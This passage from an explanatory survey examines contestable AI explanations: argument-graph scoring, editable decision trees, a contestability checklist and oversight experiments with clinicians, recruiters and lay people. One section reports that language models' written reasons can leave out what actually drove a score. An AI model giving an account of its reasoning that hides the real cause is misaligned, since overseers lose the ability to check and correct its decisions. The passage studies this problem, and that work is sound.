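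Suppose a platform uses software to decide whether to suspend a charity's account. The conclusion, "suspend this account", starts with a base score of 0.5. Two arguments support it: the account sent 400 identical messages in an hour (0.7), and several users reported it (0.5). One argument against it is that the account has broken no rules in ten years (0.6). The platform suspends an account if the conclusion's final strength is above 0.5.

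A common rule for the calculation is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines all the supporters into one number, and does the same for the attackers:

combined strength = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

The two supporters combine to 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The single attacker stays at 0.6. The rule then moves the conclusion from its base score towards 1 if support is greater, or towards 0 if attack is greater, in proportion to the difference:

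- if support is greater: strength = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack)
- if attack is greater: strength = base − base × (attack − support)

Here the result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and the platform suspends the account.

The charity explains that the messages were flood warnings, which the local council had asked it to send. A moderator accepts this and cuts the first supporter from 0.7 to 0.1. The supporters now combine to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, slightly less than the attacker's 0.6. The strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475, and the account stays open.

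The moderator could instead add "these were flood warnings" to the graph as a new argument that attacks the first supporter. If she gives it a score of 0.8, the same rule reduces that supporter from 0.7 to 0.14, and the conclusion to 0.485. The outcome is the same, but anyone who reviews the case later can see her reason for the change.

A person can also win such a dispute without changing the outcome. Suppose the software had listed the user reports twice in different words, as two supporters of 0.5 each. After the moderator's cut to 0.1, the supporters would still combine to 0.775 and the conclusion would still score about 0.59, so the platform would suspend the charity anyway. A repeated argument counts twice unless somebody notices the repetition, as with the duplicated bank deposits.

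### Finding the change that would matter

A moderator who disagrees with a result may want to know which argument is worth disputing. In the original graph, disputing the user reports wouldn't change the result, because the conclusion's strength is still 0.55 even if she deletes them. She could change it by lowering the score of the argument about the messages below 0.2, or by raising the score of the charity's clean record above 0.85.

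Finding such changes in larger graphs requires software. Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, look for changes to base scores that would put a graph's conclusions in a desired order, such as "grant the loan" above "refuse it". Their method favors small changes, and the user specifies which arguments' scores may change. In tests on small layered graphs, the search often found an answer, but for many graphs they can't guarantee that one exists or that the search will find it.

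A person may accept an argument and still think it has little to do with the conclusion. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, allow for this by giving each link between arguments a weight and each argument a score. The moderator can then agree that the charity sent 400 identical messages, leave that argument's score at 0.7, and reduce the weight of its link to suspension. If the weight is below about 0.29, the argument contributes less than 0.2 and the account stays open. Yin and colleagues' software calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to each link, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats until the conclusion reaches the strength the user asked for. They tested it without users, on artificial graphs built to resemble recommender systems and neural networks.

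Both methods find changes that would reverse the result, whether or not the facts support them. In the charity's case, the smallest such change to a single argument is to raise the score of the argument about its clean record by just over 0.25. But the real problem was with the argument about the messages, whose score would have to fall by more than 0.5. A person can use these methods to learn what she would have to establish to win, but she still needs evidence for it.

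### Correcting one case or every case

When the moderator edits the charity's graph, she fixes only the charity's case, so the next organisation that sends flood warnings will have the same trouble. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) calls correcting a single case local contestation, and presents ArgEval, a system in which a correction can also apply to later cases.

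The researchers tested ArgEval on treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) lists the possible treatments from four published clinical guidelines, and the researchers narrowed the 179 entries to nine. For each treatment, the language model writes arguments for and against, gives each argument a base score, and states the conditions under which it applies. An argument against surgery, for example, might apply only to patients below a certain level of fitness. This produces one general graph per treatment before the system receives any patient's data.

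The language model extracts the relevant facts, such as age and tumour location, from a patient's description. Ordinary code then removes every argument whose conditions the patient doesn't meet and runs DF-QuAD on the rest. The clinician sees a score for each treatment and the arguments that produced it. If she changes an argument's score in the general graph, the change affects every future patient to whom that argument applies.

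Dejl and colleagues tested this on one patient. The system rightly recommended a gentler course of radiotherapy, totaling 40 gray (the unit of radiation dose), but it ranked two unsuitable treatments, a 60-gray course and surgery, above a suitable chemotherapy drug. The graph for the 60-gray course contained the right objection, that older patients usually do better on the lower dose, but arguments about the patient's good general condition outweighed it. The researchers slightly raised the scores of the objections and lowered those of the supporting arguments, which brought the treatment's score just below 0.5.

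For surgery, the graph correctly listed the reasons for not operating, but the language model failed to identify that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The researchers rewrote the descriptions of two of the facts the model had to extract, and it then extracted them correctly.

These corrections, prompted by one patient, raised the share of treatment scores that matched the correct label across the whole dataset from 80.1% to 87.8%, or about 250 more of the 3,240 labels. ArgEval then did about as well as the same language model answering directly from the guidelines and the patient's description, which matched 87.75%.

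The test shows that the mechanism works, but it was easier than real use. Dejl and colleagues made the corrections themselves, knowing the right answers, on a version of the system picked for its moderate performance. The 360 patients were artificial, one for each combination of a few ages, fitness levels, tumour locations and other details. A third of them had a tumour in the thalamus, so an error about one such patient was likely to recur in many others. The marking was also lenient around the middle of the scale. For example, a score of 0.45 counted as correct whether the right label was "maybe recommended" or "not recommended". Dejl and colleagues report no results on a separate set of patients, and leave to future studies the question of whether clinicians can make such corrections.

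### Concepts and rules that a person can rewrite

A model can also give people something to correct by first estimating named concepts from the raw material and then computing the result from those concepts alone. A simple example is an essay marker that scores five criteria and averages them. If the result also depends on anything else, correcting a concept may not change it, just as correcting CORE-MI's labels may not change its empathy score.

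*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes a preliminary demonstration of how a cardiologist might dispute a diagnosis based on a heart trace. Existing software measures features that cardiologists already use, such as how long the electrical signal takes to pass through part of the heart, and a decision tree turns the measurements into a diagnosis. A cardiologist who thought the software had misread the trace could correct the measurement and follow the tree to a different diagnosis. The main part of the work lets people rewrite the tree itself.

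A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. A bank's tree might ask whether an applicant earns more than 30,000 and then whether she has taken a career break. Chen and colleagues' tool, CoExplain, begins with a neural network and trains a tree to imitate its predictions. On the three tasks they tried (predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease), the tree and the network agreed in about 97% of cases.

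If users could only edit the imitation, they would be in the same position as a loan applicant disputing LIME's weights. CoExplain therefore turns the edited tree back into a neural network, which replaces the old one. Every question in the tree becomes two units in the network, one active for yes and the other for no. To check whether an applicant meets two conditions at once, the network takes the two units' values, p and q, and computes:

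p and q = max(0, p + q − 1)

The result is 1 if both values are 1, and 0 if either is 0. When several paths through the tree lead to the same answer, the network adds up their values and caps the total at 1. The new network therefore follows the user's rules, so deleting the question about career breaks stops career breaks from counting.

The user can then ask CoExplain to improve her rules by training the network on past data. She can let it adjust only the cut-offs, for example by moving 30,000 to 31,500, or let it reorganise the whole tree. She can lock individual cut-offs, and two sliders control how far the tool may depart from what she wrote. Training tries to minimise:

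error on the data + λ₁ × departure from her predictions + λ₂ × departure from her tree

The sliders set λ₁ and λ₂. If both are low, the data can outweigh her input. This helps when she has guessed a cut-off for cholesterol, but it defeats the purpose when she objects to a pattern in the data. If a bank has spent twenty years refusing loans to people with career breaks, a tool trained on those decisions may restore the rule that a manager has just deleted.

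The method also works best on small problems. The trees in the study used four or five facts and had at most four levels of questions. Chen and colleagues say the technique can handle much larger networks, but they doubt that people could read the trees for them. They suggest splitting a large model into parts that a person can edit separately, but they haven't tried this.

### When the written reasons did not produce the score

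A language model can mark an essay and write fluent reasons for the score in seconds. Anyone can read these reasons and reply, so they look more contestable than a table of weights. But the model generates them in much the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe what led to the score. Dejl and colleagues cite *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) for the finding that models' written reasoning can leave out factors that affected their answers.

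Suppose the model gives an essay 2 out of 5 for structure and writes that the conclusion doesn't follow from the third paragraph, but it actually lowered the score because the essay was short. The student shows her teacher that the conclusion does follow, and the teacher agrees. If the teacher deletes the model's criticism, the score stays at 2, because the software didn't compute the score from that criticism. If the teacher gives the model the student's objection and asks it to score the essay again, neither of them can tell from the new score whether length is still affecting it.

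She could test the stated reason by rewriting the third paragraph so that the conclusion clearly follows from it, and having the model mark the essay again. If the score doesn't change in repeated trials, the stated reason probably had little to do with it. But this takes time and only rules out one explanation, so the student still wouldn't know what to dispute.

Argument graphs solve part of this problem. A fixed calculation derives the final strength from the listed arguments, so anyone can verify how changing an argument changes the strength. Dejl and colleagues call such explanations faithful, and they are faithful to the calculation.

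The language model still writes the arguments and chooses the base scores. In ArgEval, it just outputs a number for each argument when prompted. Nobody can say why an argument got 0.7 and not 0.4, and the score might reflect the same hidden influences as a score for an essay. The graph also leaves out any argument the model didn't generate. In effect, several unexplained scores on narrower questions have replaced one unexplained overall score. That is some progress, since a doctor can more easily judge how strongly age counts against a high dose of radiation than whether 0.58 is the right score for a treatment.

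ArgEval has another advantage over systems that write new arguments for each case. Its language model sets the scores before it processes any patient's description, so a detail such as the patient's sex can't influence them. That detail can still affect what the model extracts from the description, which is where the mistake about surgery occurred.

### Grading a system's contestability

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Contestability Assessment Score, which could give a buyer or regulator a single number for how contestable a system is. An organisation rates its own system on eight properties, divides each rating by the maximum, and takes a weighted average. The paper's main example is a hypothetical hospital system that looks for disease in chest X-rays and highlights the areas that influenced its answer.

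| Property | Weight | Rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Safeguards for those who contest | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
| Quality of explanations, as users rate them | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |

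The total is 0.551 out of 1, which seems generous because the hospital gives patients no way to contest a result and clinicians no way to override one in real time. Moreira and colleagues describe its safeguards as minimal, but they still get full marks because the only possible ratings are "none" and "present".

Under these weights, a system with a fully transparent model, complete records, independent audits and perfectly rated explanations would score 0.59, more than the hospital, even if nobody had any way to object. Explainability alone counts for more than openness and ease of contestation together, so the score partly measures something other than contestability.

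Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and may not suit every field. They also made an error in calculating the score for an improved version of the hospital system. Their total of 0.927 gives openness its full weight even though they rated it 1 out of 2, so either the rating should be 2 or the total should be 0.867. The questionnaire may still be useful as a checklist because it covers things that engineers forget, such as translated forms, deadlines for a reply and protection from retaliation. It doesn't cover how often a dispute leads to the right result.

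### What an edit can break

A control that lets people correct a system also lets them make it worse. Chen and colleagues warn that users may be overconfident and write bad rules into the model. In their study, models that students edited without help were right about 60% of the time on the original data, compared with 79% for the unedited model. However, the task had steered the students towards rules from different data. CoExplain's suggestions can catch some bad edits, but users may accept bad suggestions.

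Other people will make edits they know are wrong. A spammer has as much reason as the charity to claim that his messages were flood warnings, and a manager who wants to reject a candidate can lower the score of any argument for hiring them. Moreira and colleagues mention misuse only in passing. Software that calculates the smallest change needed to reverse a decision would make misuse easier, since it shows a dishonest user exactly what to claim. A platform could limit the damage by restricting which arguments each person may change, as Kampik and colleagues' method allows, and by requiring evidence for each change. For example, the charity could submit the council's request as evidence, while only a moderator could change the scores.

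A correction has larger consequences when it applies to every case. Suppose the moderator lowers the argument about identical messages from 0.7 to 0.1 for every account on the platform. A spammer has also sent 400 identical messages and drawn several reports, but he has verified his identity, which counts 0.6 in his favour. His numbers are the same as the charity's, so his strength also falls from 0.625 to 0.475, and he keeps his account.

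The moderator changed the weight given to mass messages, but she should have changed the cases in which they count. In a system like ArgEval, she could edit the conditions of the argument about mass messages so that it doesn't apply to public warnings that an authority has requested. The charity's graph would lose that argument and come out at 0.45, while the spammer's would stay at 0.625.

A flaw in a shared graph affects every case that relies on it, no matter who introduced the flaw. Versions of ArgEval that used the same language model and differed only in a few design settings matched between 44% and 85% of the labels. Dejl and colleagues think such flaws explain the variation.

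An organisation can catch many harmful edits by testing them on cases with known answers before they take effect, just as it can test reviewers. Dejl and colleagues report only the overall improvement in their case study. A gain of 250 correct labels could mean that the corrections fixed 250 labels and made none wrong, or that they fixed 400 and made 150 wrong. In the second case, the patients whose labels became wrong would have had good reason to object.

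## Experiments with people who make the decisions

Reviewers may correct an AI's errors or change its correct evaluations to wrong ones, and counting either requires knowing the right answers in advance. In an experiment, researchers know these answers and choose how often the AI is wrong. Experiments vary widely in what participants can do with an evaluation. Some let them only accept or reject it, others let them explore the evidence behind it, and at least one let them change a component of it and get a new result.

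### Pricing houses without a recommendation

Le and colleagues recruited 302 lay people in the United States, Britain and Australia to test hypothesis-driven support. Each participant judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, using six facts such as age and location, and divided 100 points among the three price levels to show how likely each was. Participants earned at least £4, plus a £2 bonus for nine or more correct answers. By design, the AI gave wrong answers for six of the 12 houses, and participants didn't know how often it was wrong.

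One group saw the AI's predicted price and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the price it referred to. The third group, which had hypothesis-driven support, got no recommendation but could pick any of the three prices from a list and see the evidence for and against it.

| Display | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 |
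| Evidence for a hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.2% | 0.295 |
| Hypothesis-driven support | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 |

Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong prices that participants also chose, and under-reliance is the share of its right prices that they didn't choose. Two of the groups never saw a prediction, so for them the figures measure agreement with the AI, not reliance in the ordinary sense. The Brier score compares people's confidence with their results, and lower is better. The hypothesis-driven group had a small but statistically significant advantage on this score. A person who reported 50% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.25, which is better than the average of all three groups. The task was hard partly because the AI's evidence pointed to the wrong price for half of the houses.

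If choosing a different price from the AI counts as an objection, the group averages give a sensitivity of about 0.28 with a recommendation and 0.61 with hypothesis-driven support. The criterion fell from 0.78 to 0.39. People with hypothesis-driven support therefore objected more readily, but they were also better at objecting to the right things. This is encouraging for Miller, although 0.61 is still poor. The teacher in the essay example had a sensitivity of 1.53 and still did more harm than good.

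Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to do the task and explain their choices in writing. Those with hypothesis-driven support used the AI's evidence more often than the others, which made their decisions worse when the evidence was bad. For one house, all the AI's evidence favoured a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one. The correct answer was high, but every participant chose medium.

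One person in the recommendation group rejected a prediction because the model did not account for the age of the house. This objection concerned one component of the prediction, but the participant could act on it only by choosing a different price. Nobody in the experiment could change a weight and see how the total changed.

Miller had expected people to find his approach harder and like it less. In this experiment, the recommendation and hypothesis-driven groups took about the same time (18 minutes) and gave similar ratings for control, difficulty, trust and willingness to use the tool. However, each person saw only one display, so they could not compare it with another.

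### Word puzzles and the evidence people require

Benk and Miller got a less favourable result. Their 290 participants in Britain judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. For instance, they might have to decide whether some of the words were names of cheeses, when a few only looked like cheese names. The AI's answers came from GPT-4, and the researchers arranged for 70% of them to be right. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

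The experiment had five groups. A control group worked alone. A second group got only a recommendation, a third got a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and a fourth got a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Nobody could correct the AI's evidence.

Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But recommendations lowered the criterion, which is the amount of evidence people required before saying that a theme was present. The criterion was 0.19 lower than in the control group when people saw a recommendation alone, 0.34 lower when an explanation came with it, and 0.21 lower when people could also explore alternatives. It was 0.09 lower with hypothesis-driven support, but that difference was not statistically significant.

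Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, because two groups can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Their example is a forensic analyst searching digital files for suspects. If she requires less evidence for a match, she will miss fewer culprits and accuse more innocent people.

The groups that got an explanation or exploration tools as well as a recommendation matter most for contestable explanations. Neither addition removed the shift, and the shift was largest in the group that got an explanation. An essay report that opens with an overall score of 3.4 and then lists five sub-scores is much closer to what these groups saw than to hypothesis-driven support.

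The contrast with hypothesis-driven support is uncertain, because its estimated shift of −0.09 has a standard error of 0.06. The data are compatible with anything from no change to a shift of about −0.2, which is as large as the shift from a recommendation alone. The baseline in Benk and Miller's statistical model was very cautious, at 1.16. If that describes a typical participant, recommendations made cautious people a little less cautious, and whether this is bad depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

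They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task told the cases apart better but had much the same criterion. These participants were still lay people doing word puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about radiologists or benefits officers.

Hypothesis-driven support was slow. People took 48.5 seconds per decision with it, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation.

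### Why only one of the two found better decisions

The AI's accuracy may explain much of the difference. In the house-price experiment, hypothesis-driven support reduced over-reliance by about 20.6 percentage points and increased under-reliance by 6.6. When the AI is wrong half the time, the benefit clearly outweighs the harm. The margin is smaller when the AI is right 70% of the time, as in the word puzzles, because people can over-rely on it only in the 30 cases in 100 where it is wrong, and can under-rely on it in the other 70. If the effects were the same, people would accept about 6.2 fewer of the AI's mistakes per 100 cases and reject about 4.6 more of its correct answers.

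Even this overstates the benefit, because a person who avoids the AI's wrong price still has to choose between two others. If half of these people pick the right one, they gain 3.1 correct answers and lose 4.6. This calculation assumes that people would treat a better AI the same way, and they may not. But it shows that the same behaviour can look like an improvement in one experiment and make no difference, or do slight harm, in another.

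The task may matter too. In a yes-or-no puzzle, evidence against "yes" is evidence for "no", so exploring each option separately can add less than it can with three prices. People can also check a word puzzle by reading the words, but most can't check how strongly a fireplace predicts a house's price.

Chance is another possible explanation. Benk and Miller divided their participants among five groups, about 58 people each if the groups were equal. A simple comparison of two groups that size would detect an effect as small as the one Le and colleagues found only a little more than half the time.

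Le and colleagues found that one kind of AI help was better than another, but they had no group that worked without AI, so they could not tell whether either kind was better than no help.

### Making people think first

Before hypothesis-driven support, the best-known remedy for over-reliance was cognitive forcing. Buçinca and two colleagues tested it in 2021 by making people decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for the answer, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance. However, Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged first made less use of the AI's advice even when it was more accurate than they were.

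*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that predicts what a person would probably choose and explains only why its own choice differs. Most explanations instead list the reasons for the AI's choice. If the system recommends swimming for a woman whom most people would tell to run, it might mention her bad knees and leave out the benefits that swimming and running share.

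In an online experiment, 628 people recommended exercise for others. Some worked without AI, some got ordinary explanations, and the rest got one of three kinds of contrastive explanation, which compare the AI's choice with an alternative. People who saw the AI's choice compared with a predicted human choice became better at making the decisions on their own than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. Comparisons with a randomly chosen alternative seemed to teach people less, but this difference was only marginally significant.

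Participants could not dispute the explanations, but the experiment is still relevant to oversight because a reviewer who understands the task better should be able to catch more errors, including those the display doesn't reveal. Buçinca and colleagues measured learning only over the short term, so they can't say whether it lasts.

### Six designs and 18 people each

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six designs for helping people plan meals for diabetes. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with the AI's answer and one added feature. The feature was a text explanation, a visual explanation, the AI's confidence, a place to enter one's own confidence, questions from the AI, or a chart of past performance.

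The AI was right 77.5% of the time. When it was right, seeing its answer led participants to correct 200 mistakes and abandon 62 correct answers. When it was wrong, they corrected 19 mistakes and abandoned 94 correct answers. Overall, their accuracy rose from about 65% to 68%, still below the 77.5% they would have reached by accepting every answer the AI gave.

The comparison of the six designs is much weaker. Only 18 people tried each one, and Chen, Luo and Sra give two different lists of the designs that improved accuracy. In the abstract, they list text explanations, confidence levels and performance charts. In the results section, they report significant gains for visual explanations and confidence levels, but no significant gain for text. They also tested whether each group improved on its own earlier answers, which doesn't show that one design is better than another.

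Participants in the design called "human feedback" only entered how confident they were, although the name sounds like a way to contest the AI. They could reject an answer but not correct anything it was based on.

### Trauma cases against the clock

Lay people's survey answers may be a poor guide to how professionals decide. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 clinicians from six American health systems, most of them doctors in surgery, emergency medicine or critical care. The clinicians listened to spoken reports on 12 simulated patients, based on injured children treated at one hospital, and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Each report lasted about 90 seconds, and the clinicians had 30 more seconds to finish answering.

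Each clinician handled three cases without help and three with a display that summarised the findings and highlighted abnormal ones. In each of the other six cases, the display also gave two recommendations at the end of the report. The researchers simulated the AI so that nine of the 12 recommendations were right.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no help. With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.79 to 1.98, so this could easily be chance. The experiment supports giving information and recommendations together over giving no help. It does not show whether adding recommendations is better than giving information alone, because the difference between those two displays was not significant.

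It is also unclear how much the recommendations themselves contributed. In a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinician had moved on before it appeared. Correct recommendations prompted a change from a wrong answer to a right one 15 times, and incorrect recommendations prompted a change from a right answer to a wrong one twice.

Clinicians in the recommendation condition also did better before they saw any recommendation. Of the final answers they gave while the report was still playing, 64% were right, compared with 55% for the display without recommendations, even though the two displays looked the same up to that point. Part of the gap arises because early mistakes that clinicians later corrected don't count as final answers. The recommendations can hardly explain the rest, since they had not yet appeared.

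This timing makes the experiment a poor test of Miller's objection to recommendations. He worried about software that tells people what to do before they have thought, but most of these clinicians had already formed a view. For some, a late recommendation worked as a second opinion. An emergency doctor said a conflicting recommendation was useful even when wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think".

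Twelve of the 35 clinicians said they ignored the recommendations. None of the 35 had a way to tell the system that it had misjudged a finding and ask for a new recommendation.

### Recruiters and lenders who could see the bias

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports how 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany responded to a sub-score that penalised people for being women, a component that should be easy to object to. The experiment took place at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

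They first asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out. The generic models favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

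The professionals worked in human resources or banking. Each made 12 choices between two applicants, and their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed. About a third decided alone, a third decided with help from a fair model, and a third decided with help from a generic one.

The screen listed each applicant's characteristics, with plus and minus signs showing how they affected the overall grade. In the researchers' example, a woman gets two minus signs for her gender and one for being Italian. The researchers also warned the professionals that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

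*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that professionals followed a generic model as often as a fair one. The generic model made them less likely to choose women and Italians. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. When asked about their preferences beforehand, Germans had tended to favour German applicants and Italians had tended to favour Italian ones.

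In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues reported that these professionals' choices matched the AI's advice 55% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance with two applicants to choose from. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the part of the Joint Research Centre responsible for the experiment, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". But a model that changes only a few of each person's choices can still produce discrimination overall if it always pushes in the same direction.

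This result counts against the idea that people will object to a faulty component once they can see it. But every group with an AI saw the plus and minus signs, so we can't tell whether the discrimination would have been worse without them. Recruiters were also paid for picking good performers, not for treating applicants fairly, and the generic models were more accurate (about 92% compared with 85%). A recruiter who noticed the minus signs therefore had a financial reason not to object to them.

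She also had no way to see what the grade would be without gender. She could still choose the woman, but she had to estimate how the two applicants would compare if gender were left out.

### Letting people rewrite the rules

In Chen and colleagues' test of CoExplain, some participants could change the model itself. The 43 participants were aged 19 to 30 and recruited through a university mailing list. They worked with decision trees for income, house prices and heart disease. One group could only read the tree, another could edit it by hand, and the third could edit it and ask the tool for improvements.

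To create a disagreement, the researchers trained the model on one part of the data and gave participants rules fitted to another part. Participants then saw 20 cases for each task and tried to predict the model's output.

| | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer, heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
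| Model's accuracy on its original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on data matching the participants' rules | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

People who edited the tree were far better at predicting the AI's answers, and the pattern was similar for income and house prices. But a rule is easier to predict if you wrote it yourself. A teacher who rewrites a marking scheme will know what mark it gives, even if the scheme is a bad one.

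The accuracy figures are more relevant to oversight. Editing made the model fit the participants' rules better but perform worse on its original data. The type of display had no statistically significant overall effect on fit to the rules. Whether the better fit or the worse performance matters depends on which data future cases resemble, and the researchers had decided that in advance by choosing what to tell participants.

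Some participants cared more about the rules making sense to them than about being right. In interviews with 14 people who edited by hand, most preferred rules that followed their own reasoning, even though the rules the researchers gave them were more accurate.

Suggestions cut the average editing time from 7.2 minutes to 3.4, and participants accepted about 90% of them. That could mean the suggestions were good or that people stopped checking. After the tool kept rejecting age as a factor, one participant concluded that "maybe I should just follow the AI and see". Chen and colleagues did not plant bad suggestions to test whether people would catch them.

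Participants did not decide any real or simulated person's case, so the experiment can't show whether editing leads to fewer wrong decisions. A more direct test would give teachers 100 essays whose correct marks are known, including ten that the software marked wrongly. One group would see only the totals, another would see the five sub-scores and the paragraphs behind them, and a third could also correct a sub-score and get a new total. The researchers would then count how many wrong marks each group fixed and how many correct marks it changed to wrong ones.

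### What a laboratory leaves out

The argument for contestable explanations rests partly on people having information that the system lacks. Most of these experiments remove that advantage. The people pricing houses were given the same six facts as the model. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their models to information that the professionals would also see. This keeps the comparison fair, but it rules out the most promising kind of dispute, in which a supervisor knows that the client was drunk or a claimant has a newer tax record. These experiments may therefore underestimate what a well-informed person could contribute.

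Experiments may overestimate how much decision support helps, because researchers need the AI to make enough errors to study. If Le and colleagues' participants reviewed 100 predictions from an AI that was wrong only ten times, and behaved as they did in the experiment, those with recommendations would avoid at most 2.6 of its mistakes and reject 16 of its correct answers. Those with hypothesis-driven support would avoid at most 4.7 and reject 22. Both groups would do worse than the AI alone, and the group with hypothesis-driven support would do worst. People would probably object less often to a tool they knew to be reliable, but these results can't show how much less, or whether they would stay attentive enough to notice its rare mistakes.

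Workload is also hard to reproduce. A paid participant has a dozen or twenty cases and nothing else to do. The extra 20 seconds that Benk and Miller's participants spent on each decision would add up to more than an hour over 200 decisions. A teacher with lessons to prepare may skip the evidence, and then the design that performed best in the laboratory could make approving a mark slower without making the teacher check it more carefully. Even the trauma experiment, with its countdown clock, left out the colleagues, interruptions and competing tasks of an emergency room.

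Professionals also worry about how their decisions could affect them personally. While designing their display, Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed clinicians who worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation, especially if the hospital kept it in the patient's record. After the experiment, others feared that their team would lose trust in them if they went against the AI. One junior surgeon said they might be more afraid to do so than a senior colleague.

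In interviews after the hiring and lending experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. Such pressures could make a person check more carefully or teach her that agreeing with the software is safer. A £2 bonus for correct answers does not reproduce pressures such as a manager's wishes or the fear of a lawsuit.

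## What people say they need in order to contest

Researchers can also use surveys, interviews and design workshops to ask people what would help them dispute an evaluation. The answers show what people look for first and which explanations they have no use for. But they are opinions, usually about hypothetical decisions, so they can't show how often people would object or how often their objections would be right.

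### Counsellors who doubted their scores

In their 2018 study of CORE-MI, Hirsch and colleagues asked 10 novice and 11 experienced counsellors to conduct a mock session of motivational interviewing. The software scored each session, and the researchers then interviewed the counsellors about their report cards.

The novices seemed willing to accept their scores because they thought the software was objective. The experienced counsellors seemed more likely to question a score that did not match their own impression of the session. However, they only had to question it in an interview, with no real client in the room and no supervisor to persuade.

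This is a problem for anyone who relies on trainees to catch the software's errors. A trainee wants a report card because she can't yet judge her own sessions well, so she also has little basis for disputing a wrong score. An experienced counsellor can compare the score with her own judgement, but long practice can also make people quick to dismiss fair criticism. The interviews don't show whether experienced counsellors are better at telling wrong scores from right ones (higher sensitivity, in signal detection terms) or just readier to object (a lower criterion).

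Northeastern University's *How good is your therapist?* (2018), a news article about the study, reports that the counsellors trusted the software highly. Hirsch thought favourable news coverage of AI was a likely reason, and quoted a therapist who had told him, "It's hard to argue with a computer." The article puts the software's accuracy at about 90% compared with a human expert. A counsellor who heard only that figure would expect the labels to be more reliable than Flemotomos and colleagues later found them to be.

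Hirsch urged therapists to speak up when they disagreed with the software, but in the interviews they mostly talked about their own work. Eighteen reflected on their use of the method's techniques, and seven on what they could improve. All 21 thought the report card could support feedback and supervision, especially as something for a trainee and supervisor to discuss. They seem to have wanted it mainly for recourse, as advice for the next session. A trainee looking for advice may not think to check whether the software missed the word "how".

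### What clinicians could not say in advance

Experts don't always know what they need until they have used a system. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes how a development team learned this at a Norwegian hospital. The team's software predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Sporsem and colleagues followed the team for 18 months and spent 73 hours observing clinicians, three of whom tried the software on nine infants.

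The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need to trust a prediction. The clinicians couldn't answer, even when the developers showed them mock-ups. So the developers gave them predictions without explanations and waited to see what they would ask.

For the first infant, the software and the clinicians agreed that the risk was low, and nobody asked any questions. For the second, the clinicians were slightly worried and had decided to examine the child again in three months, but the software estimated the risk at 1%. The specialist asked to see what the model had detected in the video, to find out whether she and the model were "thinking alike".

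The developers then watched the clinicians settle a disagreement. One clinician had noticed signs of cerebral palsy in another infant's video, and her two colleagues had not. She replayed the same ten seconds three times, pointing at the screen, until they saw the signs too. The developers copied this way of working by adding a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of video, so that clinicians could replay the stretches where the risk was high.

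The graph's hardest test was the eighth infant, for whom the software predicted a 76% risk of cerebral palsy while the clinicians thought the risk was low. The specialist's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did another standard assessment of the child's movements, on which the child did badly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of the condition but decided to keep a closer watch.

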